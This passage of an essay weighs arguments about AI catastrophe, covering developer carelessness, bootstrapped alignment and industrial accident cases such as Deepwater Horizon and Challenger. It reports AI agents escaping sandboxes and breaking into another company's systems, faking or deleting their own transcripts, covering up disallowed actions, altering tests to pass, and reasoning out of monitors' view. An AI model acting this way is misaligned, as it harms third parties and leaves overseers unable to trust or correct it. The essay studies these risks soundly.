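- trustworthy leadership;
- the ability to keep its research private;
- strong security;
- a commitment to the common good;
- a habit of looking for ways its own designs could fail;
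- enough resources, with alignment work given high priority.

A summary of MIRI's strategy from the same year said that no existing project met all of these conditions, but that there appeared to be ways for one to do so.

In 2017, MIRI treated care as necessary for success but not sufficient. It held that even an adequate project would also need a large enough lead over its rivals to spend substantial time on safety, and a detailed understanding of its own system. Its developers would have to explain what problems each part of the system was solving and why the parts were safe together. They would also have to state and check every basic assumption behind that explanation, and avoid any change that made the system harder to understand.

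In April 2022 Yudkowsky began a post, ostensibly an April Fool's joke, by writing that humanity would not solve the alignment problem "or even try very hard" (quoted in Kraus 2025, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*).

The two claims are logically independent, since even a perfectly careful industry could fail at a hard enough problem and a careless one could succeed at an easy one. But people who disagree about the first claim will usually disagree about the second too, because how much care is enough depends on how hard the problem is. Security and testing that would be adequate for a problem that tolerates mistakes could be nowhere near enough for the one Yudkowsky describes. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) says that if safety mainly requires operational excellence and caring about the future, he thinks Anthropic has some operations to fix but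 could probably succeed. If the problems go well beyond that, he writes, "things look rather grim for everyone".

Negligence also makes it hard to test the claim that even careful developers would fail, because when a careless project fails, nobody finds out whether a careful one would have succeeded. Each new example of negligence therefore supports Yudkowsky's low opinion of developers but gives little evidence about whether better developers could solve the problem.

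### Evidence that effort has limits

MIRI's own research is one example of people trying hard. In a 2022 comment on the six dimensions, Rob Bensinger of MIRI said Yudkowsky and Soares felt that their past alignment research had failed and knew of no new direction promising enough to pursue themselves. This is weak evidence that effort in general will fail. Bensinger said the work had produced results, but too slowly for the time they thought was left, and he wanted hundreds of people to try hundreds of other approaches.

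Attempts to understand how AI models work internally are a better test, because MIRI's 2017 plan required that understanding. Anthropic's interpretability team long aimed to explain neural networks fully, by breaking them into understandable components and describing how these produce behavior. On December 3, 2026, Jack Lindsey announced in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team had shifted toward research likely to help with safety within 18 months. A complete account of a model's mechanisms had proven difficult. Translating a model's internal activity into text is going better. Anthropic already runs monitors that draw on such tools, but the team does not yet consider them reliable enough to be a primary line of defense. Google DeepMind's team had described a similar move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier, in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

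Lindsey also reports that a safety method may be getting weaker as models improve. Developers watch for trouble by reading a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out while it works. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its predecessors at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. This is a mild case of what the second premise predicts, and the developers noticed it in time to look for alternatives.

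A full understanding may still be possible. Anthropic's team changed course partly because it had urgent work, such as finding out why AI systems, including Claude, had attacked real people's computers. Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) argues that networks are far easier to understand than most researchers, Cammarata included, had believed. Cammarata, who works at the interpretability company Goodfire, calls this a working hypothesis. Researchers had found almost no neurons they could interpret in the last layer of InceptionV1, an early image-recognition network. With ordinary improvements to the architecture, and the same size and training data, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer are easy to interpret. Even if the hypothesis holds for the largest language models, knowing what each neuron does would still leave much unknown about how a system would use powers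 it has never had.

Skilled and well-funded teams have not achieved the understanding that MIRI thought essential. This supports Yudkowsky and Soares's view that the problem is difficult, though people have seriously tried to solve it for only a few years. The companies that employ these teams have kept building stronger models. People who think such complete understanding is unnecessary would not call this conduct careless.

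### The step-by-step reply

Yudkowsky and Soares compare their prediction to saying that an ice cube will melt. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* accepts that an AI takeover is plausible but argues that their confidence is unjustified, because developers may never have to align a superintelligence themselves. They might only need a trustworthy system about as capable as an excellent human researcher. Ten thousand copies working at ten times human speed would do 100,000 researcher-years of work in a year. They could build a slightly more capable successor that people could still trust, and that successor could do the same, so no system would ever have to align one vastly smarter than itself.

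A second version of the story assumes less at the start. Developers train agents to do machine learning projects that would take a human expert a year, and check that the agents follow instructions. They then have the agents build a system that can be trusted with two-year projects. This works only if building such a system is a one-year project. Large numbers of the weaker agents could supervise the stronger system together. They could also test it on past forecasting questions, using answers that were withheld from it. After many rounds, the systems might be safe even with enormous power, although the first agents would not have been.

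Whether this works depends on whether errors accumulate or shrink. In an invented example, each of twenty handovers has a 2% chance of producing an untrustworthy successor, so the whole chain succeeds about 67% of the time. If the risk starts at 2% but halves with each generation, because better-aligned systems are better at alignment, the chain succeeds about 96% of the time. The reply rests on the hope of something like the second case, and states openly that it is unclear how hard the process would be to start.

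Yudkowsky and Soares anticipate this proposal in their book. They write that "a merely human-level AI wouldn't be able to solve the problem either", and that one that surpassed human geniuses would be too dangerous to trust until somebody had solved the problem. According to the reply, the proposal doesn't need a genius, only agents that behave on next year's research tasks as they did on very similar ones in training.

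Commenters on the reply objected that its first step assumes the alignment problem is already solved. One pointed out that Claude still cheated on one-hour programming tasks. A program can check whether a model has altered the tests it was supposed to pass, but there is no such check on an argument that a new design will make the next AI more obedient. Another commenter recalled an early experiment in which a simulated hand learned to appear to hold a ball, because that was easier than holding it and fooled the human graders.

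The reply's writer agreed that people must align the first system themselves, but thought they could, since it need not do much more work than they can evaluate. The remaining, narrower disagreement is about whether people can tell if a roughly human-level researcher is doing honest safety work. Companies already depend on the answer. Mowshowitz reprints a list of criticisms that includes the fact that Claude now "leads" 26% of AI development tasks, and Lindsey mentions attempts by AI systems to cover up disallowed actions. If the reply is right, carelessness matters again, because a developer that skips its checks at the first handover could pass a hidden fault to every later system.

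### Has full diligence ever failed?

In a clear example, a developer would search for the danger with the best available methods, take every known precaution and be willing to stop. Its system would still do serious harm while pursuing aims nobody intended. Independent investigators would then look for a further precaution that a competent specialist would have taken, and find none.

The best-known recent incident does not show that even careful developers would fail. In July 2026, AI agents taking a cybersecurity test at OpenAI escaped their sandboxes and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The physicist Barak Shoshany argued that this left containment and monitoring "disproven". Henry (2026) disagrees in *Unread, Not Unreadable*, because OpenAI reported that its monitoring system was not running and would otherwise have alerted its security team more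 than a day before the break-in.

But monitoring might not have stayed reliable for long. METR, which investigated the incident, found that the agents had researched how to fake, edit or delete their own transcripts. About 7% of the transcripts it evaluated contained successful small-scale fakery, and it could not rule out having missed better attempts. Henry adds that, as far as the published reports show, nobody examined the model's internal activity either, so the incident provides little evidence of how well such an examination would have worked.

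No publicly known incident clearly meets the full description. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the first such incident may also be the last, so they would expect to have seen none so far. But people who think careful developers would succeed also expect none, so the lack of incidents favors neither side. A fairer test would use failures that people can survive. Before training a stronger model, a developer could state which safety methods it expects to keep working, use all of them, and let outsiders check the results. If the methods kept working over several large jumps in capability, the second premise would look much weaker. If they kept failing at companies that took every precaution, it would be much harder to blame the failures on carelessness.

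## The view that skipping known precautions is enough for a catastrophe

Yudkowsky and Soares expect even careful developers to fail at alignment. Other writers think a catastrophe could happen even if alignment turns out to be fairly easy, because a developer could know what to do and not do it. This argument assumes less, requiring only that an AI system can do enormous harm, that a precaution would prevent the harm, and that one developer skips that precaution, however careful its rivals are.

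### Dickens's steam engine

Anthropic researcher Chris Olah has drawn a graph of how hard alignment might be. The steam engine is near the easy end, the Apollo program is further along, and P versus NP, an unsolved problem in computer science, is beyond that. In *If AI alignment is only as hard as building the steam engine*, Michael Dickens (2026) argues that humanity would probably die even if alignment is at the easy end.

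Dickens describes two ways for this to happen. In the first, the leading developer builds a system that is almost powerful enough to kill everyone, works out how it is misaligned, including how it fakes good behavior, and fixes it. The developer then builds a superintelligence, and the same methods fail. Small changes would make them work, but the new system is clever enough to pass the tests that caught its predecessor, and it escapes its sandbox before anyone notices the problem. Dickens compares this to the first steam-powered vehicle, which Nicolas-Joseph Cugnot built in 1769. Cugnot left out brakes, which no earlier steam machine had needed, and allegedly drove into a wall.

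In the second scenario, the developer already knows how to align a superintelligence, but the work takes time. It builds one without doing that work, either because it fears that a competitor will finish first or because its chief executive wants power.

Only the developer that rushes is careless. The one whose methods fail on the first try may have done everything a careful expert would have done. Its case resembles Yudkowsky and Soares's argument in that it gets no second chance, though its problem is easier. This developer is negligent only if it had good reason to expect its methods to stop working.

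Several commenters on Dickens's post thought the first-try scenario did not belong in an easy world. They read Olah's graph as rating a problem as hard as the steam engine only if engineers can try, fail and try again, so a problem that kills everyone at the first mistake must be harder than that. Another commenter thought the graph measured total effort, which would allow for Dickens's scenario. One commenter also asked how Dickens got from the possibility that new faults will appear in a more capable system to the claim that they probably will.

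Dickens's off-the-cuff estimate is a 10% chance of extinction from misalignment if alignment is easy and the methods that work on weaker systems also work on a superintelligence. In that case the methods would work on the first try, so most of the 10% presumably comes from developers who do not use them. By this estimate, carelessness alone is a serious danger but probably would not cause extinction. The "likely" in his full title depends mostly on his expectation that the methods will not carry over to a superintelligence.

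As evidence that developers would rush, Dickens points to their general attitude. In *Worlds where we solve AI alignment on purpose* (2026), he contrasts the industry with the Apollo program and estimates that research on making AI more capable gets about 100 times as much investment as alignment research. He puts the chance of extinction on the present course at 25% or more. The spending ratio is weak evidence about skipped precautions, though, because an easy problem might not need much money.

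### Whether developers are up to the easy version

Dickens was answering *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* by Evan Hubinger (2025), who leads an alignment team at Anthropic. Hubinger considers a world in which developers only have to train away bad behavior that they can easily detect. He says failing in that world would be "particularly embarrassing", but he doesn't expect it and thinks "we're very much up to that challenge". In most of the post, he argues that the real problem may be much harder.

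Hubinger's confidence about the easy version comes from how developers correct mistakes now. If a person can tell from a record of a model's actions that it did something wrong, the developer can change the training and check again until the behavior stops. He says this has worked so far because the misaligned models have been easy to catch. For example, they wrote out their bad reasoning in plain words, and researchers could bring out the behavior with fake scenarios. In replies to comments on the post, he agreed that current investment in alignment is working, and added that Anthropic still relies heavily on people reviewing what its models do.

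All of this is evidence that a developer can do the easy work, but Dickens doubts that every developer will. He and Hubinger could both be right. Hubinger was adapting a document he had written for colleagues at Anthropic, so his "we" may mean one company with a large safety staff. Dickens's argument requires only one powerful developer that doesn't have time for the easy work.

Hubinger and his colleague Jan Leike agree that developers are still working on the easy version of the alignment problem. According to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*, Leike describes current alignment work as "on easy mode" because models are not yet really superhuman. If they are right, how companies behave now is a fair test of whether they can be trusted with an easy problem, and a serious accident at this stage would count against Hubinger's side of the argument.

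### Khlaaf on "rogue" AI

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems in July 2026, headlines said that the machines had gone rogue. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI, called this the wrong story in an interview quoted on the website of the AI Now Institute, where she works. She blamed OpenAI for "sidelining very basic engineering practices" that could have prevented the break-in. She thinks OpenAI benefits when people believe the models have intentions of their own, because the company then escapes responsibility and its products look extremely powerful.

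Khlaaf's point about engineering does not depend on the one about intentions. A sandbox is supposed to hold whatever is inside it, so an engineer can design one without knowing whether the program has aims. A reader who thinks the agents really were pursuing goals can still accept that OpenAI should have contained them.

The accident required both poor containment and misbehaving agents, so the poor containment does not show that the agents were behaving as OpenAI intended. Either a sound sandbox or well-behaved agents would have prevented the damage. The word "rogue" draws attention to the agents' behavior, which is harder to fix than the sandbox.

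Khlaaf overstates her case when she says basic practice could have "perfectly" prevented the incident. Switching on OpenAI's monitoring system would have been an ordinary precaution, but it may not stay effective against agents that can fake parts of their own transcripts.

### The company that does the sum

Why would a company leave out a precaution it knows about? In 1984 the political scientists Robert Kagan and John Scholz described a common picture of the lawbreaking firm, which they called the amoral calculator. Such a firm cares only about profit. It compares what it would gain by breaking a rule, G, with the penalty, F, multiplied by the probability p of having to pay it, and breaks the rule if

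G > p × F.

Suppose a regulator requires Tarn, the hypothetical developer from earlier, to run its $2 million blackout test. If Tarn expects a 1 in 50 chance of being caught skipping the test and a fine of $50 million, the expected penalty is $1 million, and it skips the test. If inspections raise the chance to 1 in 20, the expected penalty is $2.5 million, and it runs the test. In both cases, Tarn takes the people who might die in a blackout into account only as fines and damages it expects to pay.

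Under the formula, regulators simply have to make violations cost more than they save. That gets harder as the possible harm grows. A company worth $500 billion cannot pay for $10 trillion of damage, so its owners have a financial reason to count at most a twentieth of that damage when they decide on precautions. If the harm were human extinction, nobody would be alive to collect damages.

Kagan and Scholz did not think every violation fits this model. Some firms break rules that they sincerely consider unreasonable, and others are badly run. The model assumes that the firm has noticed the risk and can calculate accurately, so it describes recklessness and indifference better than ordinary negligence. In the sociologist Diane Vaughan's rival account, the people involved make no such calculation because they no longer see a breach as a breach.

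### Deepwater Horizon

On April 20, 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon was finishing an exploratory well called Macondo, in deep water off Louisiana. BP designed the well and made the main decisions, Transocean supplied the rig and its crew, and Halliburton pumped the cement. The plan was to seal the well and leave it for later production. The weight of heavy drilling mud had been holding the oil and gas down, but the crew was about to replace much of it with seawater, which is far lighter. While they did this, the cement at the bottom would be the only physical barrier between the oil and the rig.

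BP had two ways to check the cement. One was a cement bond log, which involves lowering instruments into the well to find out where the cement has gone. Contractors were already on the rig to run one, but BP sent them back to shore. BP's internal guidance called for a log, but its decision tree for this well did not, because as much fluid had come back up during the cement job as the crew had pumped down. That was a good sign but not proof. A BP manager later said the log would have taken 10 to 12 hours and cost about $528,000, though the contractor's estimate was under $200,000. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Louisiana, in *Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law* (2014), found that BP had skipped the log mainly to save time and money, and that the log would have shown the cement in the wrong place.

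That left the negative pressure test. To imitate the effect of removing the mud, the crew bleeds the pressure inside the well down to zero, then closes the well and watches. The pressure stays at zero if the seal is good and climbs if something is getting in. According to *The Macondo Well and the Blowout* (2011), by the National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill, the crew tried three times to bleed off the pressure in the drill pipe, and each time it came back, finally reaching 1,400 pounds per square inch. BP's supervisor then had them repeat the test on the kill line, a narrow pipe that runs from the rig to the valves on the seabed. Nothing flowed from the kill line for thirty minutes, but the drill pipe still showed 1,400, even though the two pipes led to the same place and should have given the same reading. At about 8 p.m. the supervisors declared the test a success.

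They explained the persistent pressure as a "bladder effect", in which heavy mud pressed on a rubber seal and the seal passed the pressure on. No witness at the trial had heard of such an effect excusing a failed test. Five days after the blowout, one of the supervisors set out the theory in an email, and a BP vice president replied with more than five hundred question marks.

Nothing flowed from the kill line, probably because something had blocked it. Drillers pump a fluid called a spacer into the well to separate the mud from the seawater. For its spacer, BP used leftover material meant for plugging cracks in rock, which one expert compared to tar. BP believed that once the material had been through the well, the crew could legally dump it in the sea instead of shipping it ashore as hazardous waste. Four days earlier, a contractor had warned BP by email that the material might plug small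 openings. The decision to save money on waste disposal very likely produced the false reading that persuaded everyone the well was safe.

BP had one more chance at 8:52 p.m., when its supervisor on the rig, Don Vidrine, telephoned Mark Hafle, a senior drilling engineer in Houston. Hafle told him that a properly arranged test could not show pressure in one pipe and none in the other. The district court found that when the call ended at 9:02, the crew had about 36 minutes to close the well before gas got past the valves on the seabed. But Hafle did not pursue the matter, and at 9:14 Vidrine ordered the pumping to continue. The first explosion came at 9:49. Eleven people died, and oil poured into the Gulf of Mexico for 87 days. Carrigan puts the spill at 4.9 million barrels in *Reform in Real Time*.

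The federal regulator had done little to prevent this. The Minerals Management Service wrote the safety rules for offshore drilling and also collected the government's income from it, including about $34 million that BP had paid for the right to drill at Macondo. Its rules did not require a negative pressure test, and neither they nor the industry's written standards explained how to carry one out. The commission listed the failure of government oversight as one of the root causes. Requiring the test would have changed nothing, since BP ran it voluntarily, but a rule on how to interpret the result, or on whom to call if it was confusing, might have helped.

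### What the court decided

In 2014 the district court held that BP had been grossly negligent under the Clean Water Act. Its reasoning follows Hand's. A blowout could do immense harm and this well was especially risky, so BP owed a great deal of care. Repeating the test was an "extremely light burden" by comparison. The court also thought an honest mistake unlikely, because the test is pass or fail and every expert, including BP's own, agreed that this one had failed. It also found BP reckless, since Vidrine and Hafle both knew facts that would have alarmed a reasonable person in their position.

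| Company | Degree of fault | Share | Main reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| BP | Reckless | 67% | Had the final say on the test, chose the spacer, skipped the log and ignored its own engineer's observation |
| Transocean | Negligent | 30% | Agreed that the test had passed, closed the well too late and maintained the emergency valves badly |
| Halliburton | Negligent | 3% | Missed a warning sign while monitoring the well |

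Halliburton's share of the fault is small because some of its carelessness did not cause the blowout. The court called its conduct over the cement "egregious", since it had pumped a mixture that most of its own tests had shown to be unstable. But the court concluded that the cement had failed because it was in the wrong place, and so found Halliburton not at fault for the mixture.

BP was less of an amoral calculator than its savings suggest. The commission wrote that BP was soon paying out tens of billions of dollars. If a blowout cost even $20 billion, a $528,000 log was worth buying out of pure self-interest as long as it lowered the chance of one by more than about 1 in 38,000. BP itself classed Macondo among its riskier wells, so a competent amoral calculator would have bought the log. The court named only three decisions as profit-driven: the log, the spacer, and drilling the last hundred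 feet with little or no margin of safety. It did not say that profit drove the misreading of the test. It also found that the recklessness had not come from corporate policy, which spared BP punitive damages.

The commission was more cautious about motive. It wrote that many of the decisions had saved time and money "whether purposeful or not", and blamed poor management at all three companies. BP had no formal way of checking whether a cheaper choice was as safe as the alternative. People on the project could easily see the cost of ten hours of rig time, but nobody's schedule included the possible $20 billion loss. The commission's account is closer to Kagan and Scholz's badly run firm, although some people were making calculations that included only part of the cost.

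The people, equipment and knowledge needed to prevent the Macondo disaster were available on the day, so no unsolved problem stood in the way. An interim report from the National Academies traced the accident to the decision to proceed after repeated tests had indicated that the cement was not holding.

### What hindsight does to the evidence

People who know the outcome of an event tend to overestimate how easily those involved could have foreseen it. Psychologists call this hindsight bias, and it makes skipped precautions look more obvious than they were. An investigator who knows that a rig exploded at 9:49 will find the important number in the 9:08 data much faster than a driller watching dozens of numbers scroll past.

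The court tried to allow for this. Between 9:01 and 9:08, pressure in the drill pipe rose by 100 pounds per square inch when it should have been falling. The court found that a well-trained person might reasonably have missed such a small change. It was stricter about a rise of 246 pounds over the next six minutes, when the pumps were off, and stricter still about the crew's failure to close the well at 9:31, after noticing something wrong.

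The most famous line from the case shows how hindsight can make a decision look more careless than it was. Using a computer model, Halliburton had recommended 21 centralizers, devices that keep the pipe in the middle of the hole so that cement flows evenly around it. BP used six, and an engineer wrote in an email, "who cares, it's done, end of story, will probably be fine". Using fewer saved ten hours, but BP's managers also had safety in mind, because they thought the extra centralizers might come loose and jam the pipe. The court found that using six did not cause the cement to fail.

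Some of the other evidence may have the same weakness. Vidrine told investigators that the test results had looked "squirrely" to him, and Hafle said he had expected a bad cement job, but both were speaking after the explosion. The contractor's warning about the spacer and BP's guidance on the log are better evidence because they were written before it. Similarly, a memo written before an AI company's release is much better evidence of what its staff knew than an employee's later memory of having been worried.

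### From one well to a general claim

Deepwater Horizon shows that carelessness can be enough for a disaster, but not how often it is. The court acknowledged that operators do not always run a cement bond log, and most wells where they skip it never lead to a trial. Any estimate of how dangerous the omission is would have to include those wells.

Transocean had already come close to a blowout in the North Sea. In December 2009, one of its crews there declared a negative pressure test successful and began replacing mud with seawater. The barrier failed and mud spewed onto the rig floor, but the crew closed the well in time. Transocean lost 11 days of work and more than £5 million. It made a presentation about the accident, warning crews to be vigilant when only one barrier was left, but by its own account the presentation never reached the Deepwater Horizon.

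Someone who holds the carelessness view can point out that the company had a precise warning four months in advance and failed to pass it on. A skeptic can reply that a similar mistake on the North Sea rig led to the loss of eleven days, rather than the eleven deaths on the other rig, because the next safeguard worked. How much danger a skipped precaution adds depends on how many other safeguards remain and how well they work. Dickens's rushing developer is frightening mainly because Dickens assumes that no other safeguards would remain against a superintelligence.

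The comparison is also weaker for some AI dangers than for others. Drillers agreed on what a failed test looked like, so BP's mistake was clear by the standards of its own industry. A developer can apply similarly clear standards to a sandbox by checking whether it is sealed and whether anyone is watching the alarms. But there is no accepted pass-or-fail test of whether a highly capable system will keep behaving well once it has new powers, so developers have no such test to skip.

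## The view that sound organizations drift into unsafe practice

The court that judged BP could point to a telephone call and to two men who should have been alarmed. Some accident researchers think this kind of judgment starts too late in the chain of events. They argue that disasters often happen in organizations that have rules, mostly follow them and employ competent people who want nobody to get hurt. Such an organization becomes dangerous through a long series of small decisions, each of which looks reasonable at the time. Honest error describes this poorly because the warnings arrive for years, and carelessness seems wrong too because people examine the warnings and sincerely conclude that it is safe to go on.

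The sociologist Diane Vaughan made the best-known case for this view in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), which popularized the phrase "normalization of deviance". She relies on an unusually full record of how NASA and a contractor came to accept damage to a rubber seal.

### The O-ring record

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds into its flight, killing all seven people aboard. A joint in one of its two solid rocket boosters had failed. Morton Thiokol built the boosters in segments and sealed each joint with putty and two rubber O-rings, the second as a backup. The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that neither Thiokol nor NASA had expected hot gas to touch the rings.

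The first warning came in a 1977 pressure test, when the joint opened slightly as the pressure rose instead of closing. This could leave the backup ring touching nothing. Leon Ray, an engineer at the Marshall Space Flight Center, which managed the boosters for NASA, called it "unacceptable" to leave the design unchanged. He then wrote two memos for his branch chief to sign, warning in the first of hot gas leaks and "resulting catastrophic failure". The commission found no reply to either memo.

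In December 1982 Marshall conceded that the backup ring might not work and reclassified the joint as a part whose failure alone could destroy the shuttle. NASA's rules required a backup for such parts, but officials waived the requirement in March 1983, less than a week before the next launch. The man who approved the waiver remembered the boosters as "one of the least worrisome things we had in the program".

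Meanwhile the shuttle was flying, and inspectors were taking the recovered boosters apart after each flight.

| Flight | What inspectors found | What NASA and Thiokol did |
|---|---|---|
| 2 (November 1981) | Hot gas had eaten 0.053 inches into a primary ring | Did not mention it at the top-level review before flight 3 |
| 10 (February 1984) | Erosion of primary rings in two joints | Calculated that erosion could not exceed 0.090 inches, noted that a ring with 0.095 inches missing had sealed in a laboratory, and accepted erosion on later flights |
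| 15 (January 1985, at 53°F the coldest launch so far) | Soot had blown past primary rings in both boosters, and heat had reached a backup ring for the first time | Thiokol called the condition "not desirable but is acceptable" |
| 17 (April 1985) | A primary ring where the nozzle joins the booster had lost 0.171 inches and never sealed; the backup held, but had eroded too | Marshall's booster manager, Lawrence Mulloy, imposed a formal constraint on launches, then waived it six times in a row before Challenger |
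| 22 (October 1985) | More erosion and soot | Did not mention it at the top-level review before flight 23 |

The rings in these joints had heat damage after two of the first nine flights (one pair of boosters sank before anyone could inspect it) and twelve of the next fifteen. A safety check caused part of the increase. After assembling a joint, technicians pumped air between the rings to make sure they sealed, and NASA raised the pressure so that putty could not hide a faulty ring. The higher pressure made holes in the putty, which let jets of hot gas reach the rubber. As the pressure went from 50 to 100 to 200 pounds per square inch, the share of flights with damage in the nozzle joints went from 12 to 56 to 88 percent. Engineers at both organizations knew about the connection and kept the higher pressure because they wanted to be sure that each joint passed.

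Vaughan found the same cycle each time. A sign of danger appeared, officials acknowledged it, engineers reviewed the evidence, officials accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew. Each review compared the new damage with what the last one had accepted, so the standard shifted without anyone deciding to change it. The physicist Richard Feynman, who sat on the commission, called this "a kind of Russian roulette", in which every safe flight became a reason to worry less about the next.

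The arithmetic supports him. If every launch had a 1 in 25 chance of disaster, the chance of 24 safe launches in a row would still be about 38 percent. A run of that length is strong evidence only against failure rates above roughly 12 percent. Even that assumes conditions stay the same, and Challenger launched in far colder weather than any earlier shuttle.

### Why nobody stopped it

Vaughan rejects the claim, made in many accounts of Challenger, that managers gambled with lives to keep to a schedule. One reason is that NASA did ground the shuttle when it saw a clear threat, such as a cracked fuel duct in the main engine. In *System Effects*, which looks back on both shuttle disasters, Vaughan attributes NASA's different response to the O-ring damage to the way the evidence arrived. Some signals were mixed, since a damaged flight was often followed by a clean one, which suggested that the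 latest fix had worked. Others were weak because they came from circumstances that seemed unlikely to recur, such as a record cold spell in Florida. Eventually the signals became routine, and engineers took a familiar pattern of damage to mean that the machine was behaving as they had predicted.

Budget and schedule pressure made this worse. NASA needed regular launches to secure its annual funding from Congress, and Vaughan argues that its engineers came to see meeting budgets and deadlines as part of good engineering. They found it hard to halt a launch when the danger was ambiguous rather than obvious.

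Her third factor is structural secrecy, meaning that an organization's structure can hide how serious a problem is, even when nobody conceals anything. After flight 15, for example, Thiokol's analysis of the damage filled 18 pages and named low temperature as a factor. By the time it reached the top-level review, it was a one-page chart that did not mention temperature. The review was meant to catch mistakes, but the senior officials had no way to test the engineers' conclusions and approved them.

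The tracking system failed in a similar way. In December 1985 Thiokol asked Marshall to close the O-ring problem, although a task force was still looking for a solution. When the commission asked Brian Russell, the engineer who drafted the request, why he had done so, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." Five days before the launch, someone at Marshall marked the problem closed, which Mulloy later testified was a mistake. As a result, the final reviews of Challenger did not list the seal as an open issue.

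### The night before the launch

On January 27, the forecast temperature for the next morning's launch was 26°F. Cold makes rubber stiff, and Thiokol's Roger Boisjoly compared sealing the joint with a cold ring to "trying to shove a brick into a crack versus a sponge". In flight, the joint had to seal within a fraction of a second. Thiokol had tested how well a squeezed ring springs back as the metal moves away from it. At 100°F the ring never lost contact. At 75°F it lost contact for 2.4 seconds, and at 50°F it had still not regained contact after ten minutes, when the engineers ended the test.

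That evening, in a teleconference that the Presidential Commission reconstructed from testimony, Thiokol's vice president of engineering, Robert Lund, recommended against launching below 53°F. NASA's managers objected. George Hardy of Marshall said he was "appalled", though he added that he would not launch against the contractor's advice. Mulloy pointed out that there was no launch rule on joint temperature, and that the shuttle might not fly until April under the one Thiokol was proposing. Someone noted that flight 22 had also returned with soot behind an O-ring, after a launch at 75°F. Boisjoly could not quantify his concern when asked.

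Thiokol asked for five minutes to talk privately and took about thirty. Boisjoly showed his photographs of the soot again, and a colleague sketched the joint for the managers until he saw he was not getting through. Then a senior vice president told Lund to "take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat". Four managers made the decision, and Thiokol came back on the line to recommend launching. A NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed, and nobody spoke. The launch director and three other senior officials testified that they had never heard about the engineers' objections.

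Lund explained that Thiokol was used to proving to Marshall that its motors were ready, but that night "we had to prove to them that we weren't ready". He did not notice the change until days later. The available data could not settle the matter, so whichever side had to prove its case was going to lose. NASA's usual practice put that burden on the side that wanted to launch.

A better analysis of the flight history might have changed the argument. The managers looked only at flights with damaged joints, whose temperatures ranged from 53°F to 75°F with no obvious pattern. When flights without damage are included, the kind of joint that failed had been damaged on all four launches at 63°F or below, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature made no difference, the four coldest flights would all be among the seven with damage only about 1 time in 300.

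### Whether the lesson held

Seventeen years later NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia. A piece of insulating foam fell off its fuel tank 81.7 seconds after launch and broke open the heat shield on the left wing. Hot air entered the wing during the return to Earth on February 1, 2003, and seven more astronauts died. Foam had been hitting shuttles for years. Soon after the accident the program's manager held up a large piece of it and told reporters, "We were comfortable with it."

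The parallel extends to the burden of proof. While Columbia was in orbit, engineers tried three times to get help from outside NASA to photograph the wing. Managers did not believe foam could do serious harm and would not pursue the pictures until someone showed that the shuttle was in danger, which was hard to do without pictures. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) found that NASA had tolerated the foam problem without enough engineering justification and that its safety staff had kept silent. It gives these organizational causes as much weight as the foam itself.

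After Challenger, NASA moved or retired the managers involved, brought astronauts into management and set up a new safety office. But Vaughan writes that the office never got the direct authority the presidential commission had called for, and that safety staff at NASA's centers still got their funding from the programs they checked. Budget cuts then reduced their number. Each safe return also revived the belief that flying the shuttle was routine. The pattern is hard to explain by bad character, because different managers repeated it with a different part of the shuttle.

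However, Columbia is not entirely independent support for her theory, because Vaughan largely wrote the chapter of the board's report that compares the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight*. The reforms also did not necessarily fail. The shuttle flew safely 87 times between the disasters, compared with 24 times before the first, and Vaughan concedes that any mistakes the changes prevented are invisible in hindsight.

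### Complexity, cost and competition

Charles Perrow, also a sociologist, went further than Vaughan in *Normal Accidents* (1984), arguing that some technologies will produce accidents however well people run them. These systems are complex, so their parts affect one another in ways that nobody planned or can easily see, and tightly coupled, so a fault spreads before anyone can step in. His leading example was Three Mile Island, the Pennsylvania reactor that partly melted down in 1979 after a valve stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close, and the operators, working from contradictory readings, made things worse. Extra safeguards can help, but each adds parts that interact with the rest. Perrow concluded that society should give up the most dangerous of these technologies, including nuclear power.

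A normal accident could happen even to a team that had investigated every anomaly, whereas a drifting organization has had years of warnings it could have acted on. Vaughan says both shuttle accidents might have been prevented.

In 1997, the Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen described work as taking place in a space with three boundaries. Beyond the first, the organization goes bankrupt; beyond the second, its staff have more work than they can bear; and beyond the third, accidents happen. Managers push away from the first boundary and workers from the second, and both pushes move the organization toward the third. People see costs and workloads every day, but they usually can't see the safety boundary, and its position also depends on what everyone else is doing. One crew's shortcut may be harmless as long as the other safeguards hold, so the crew can get away with it without learning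 how close it is to an accident.

Sidney Dekker, who writes about aviation safety, developed this idea in *Drift into Failure* (2011). One of his cases is Alaska Airlines Flight 261, which crashed in 2000 and killed 88 people after a screw mechanism in the tail wore out for lack of grease. When the aircraft's predecessor entered service in the 1960s, mechanics were expected to grease the mechanism every 300 to 350 flight hours. By 1996 the airline's interval had grown to about 2,550 hours, more than seven times as long, through a series of increases that each looked modest.

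Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe applied this kind of thinking to AI in *Thinking About Risks From AI* (2019). They observed that people usually sort AI risks into accidents and misuse, categories that focus attention on the last step before the harm. They proposed adding structural risks, which come from the incentives and competition surrounding a technology. Their example is the self-driving Uber car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had detected her in time to brake, but engineers had switched off its emergency braking because they feared that frequent stops would make it look worse than competitors' cars. The engineers also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was thinking of cancelling the project. Replacing them would not have removed the pressure, though they may still have been to blame.

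### Four mechanisms in AI companies

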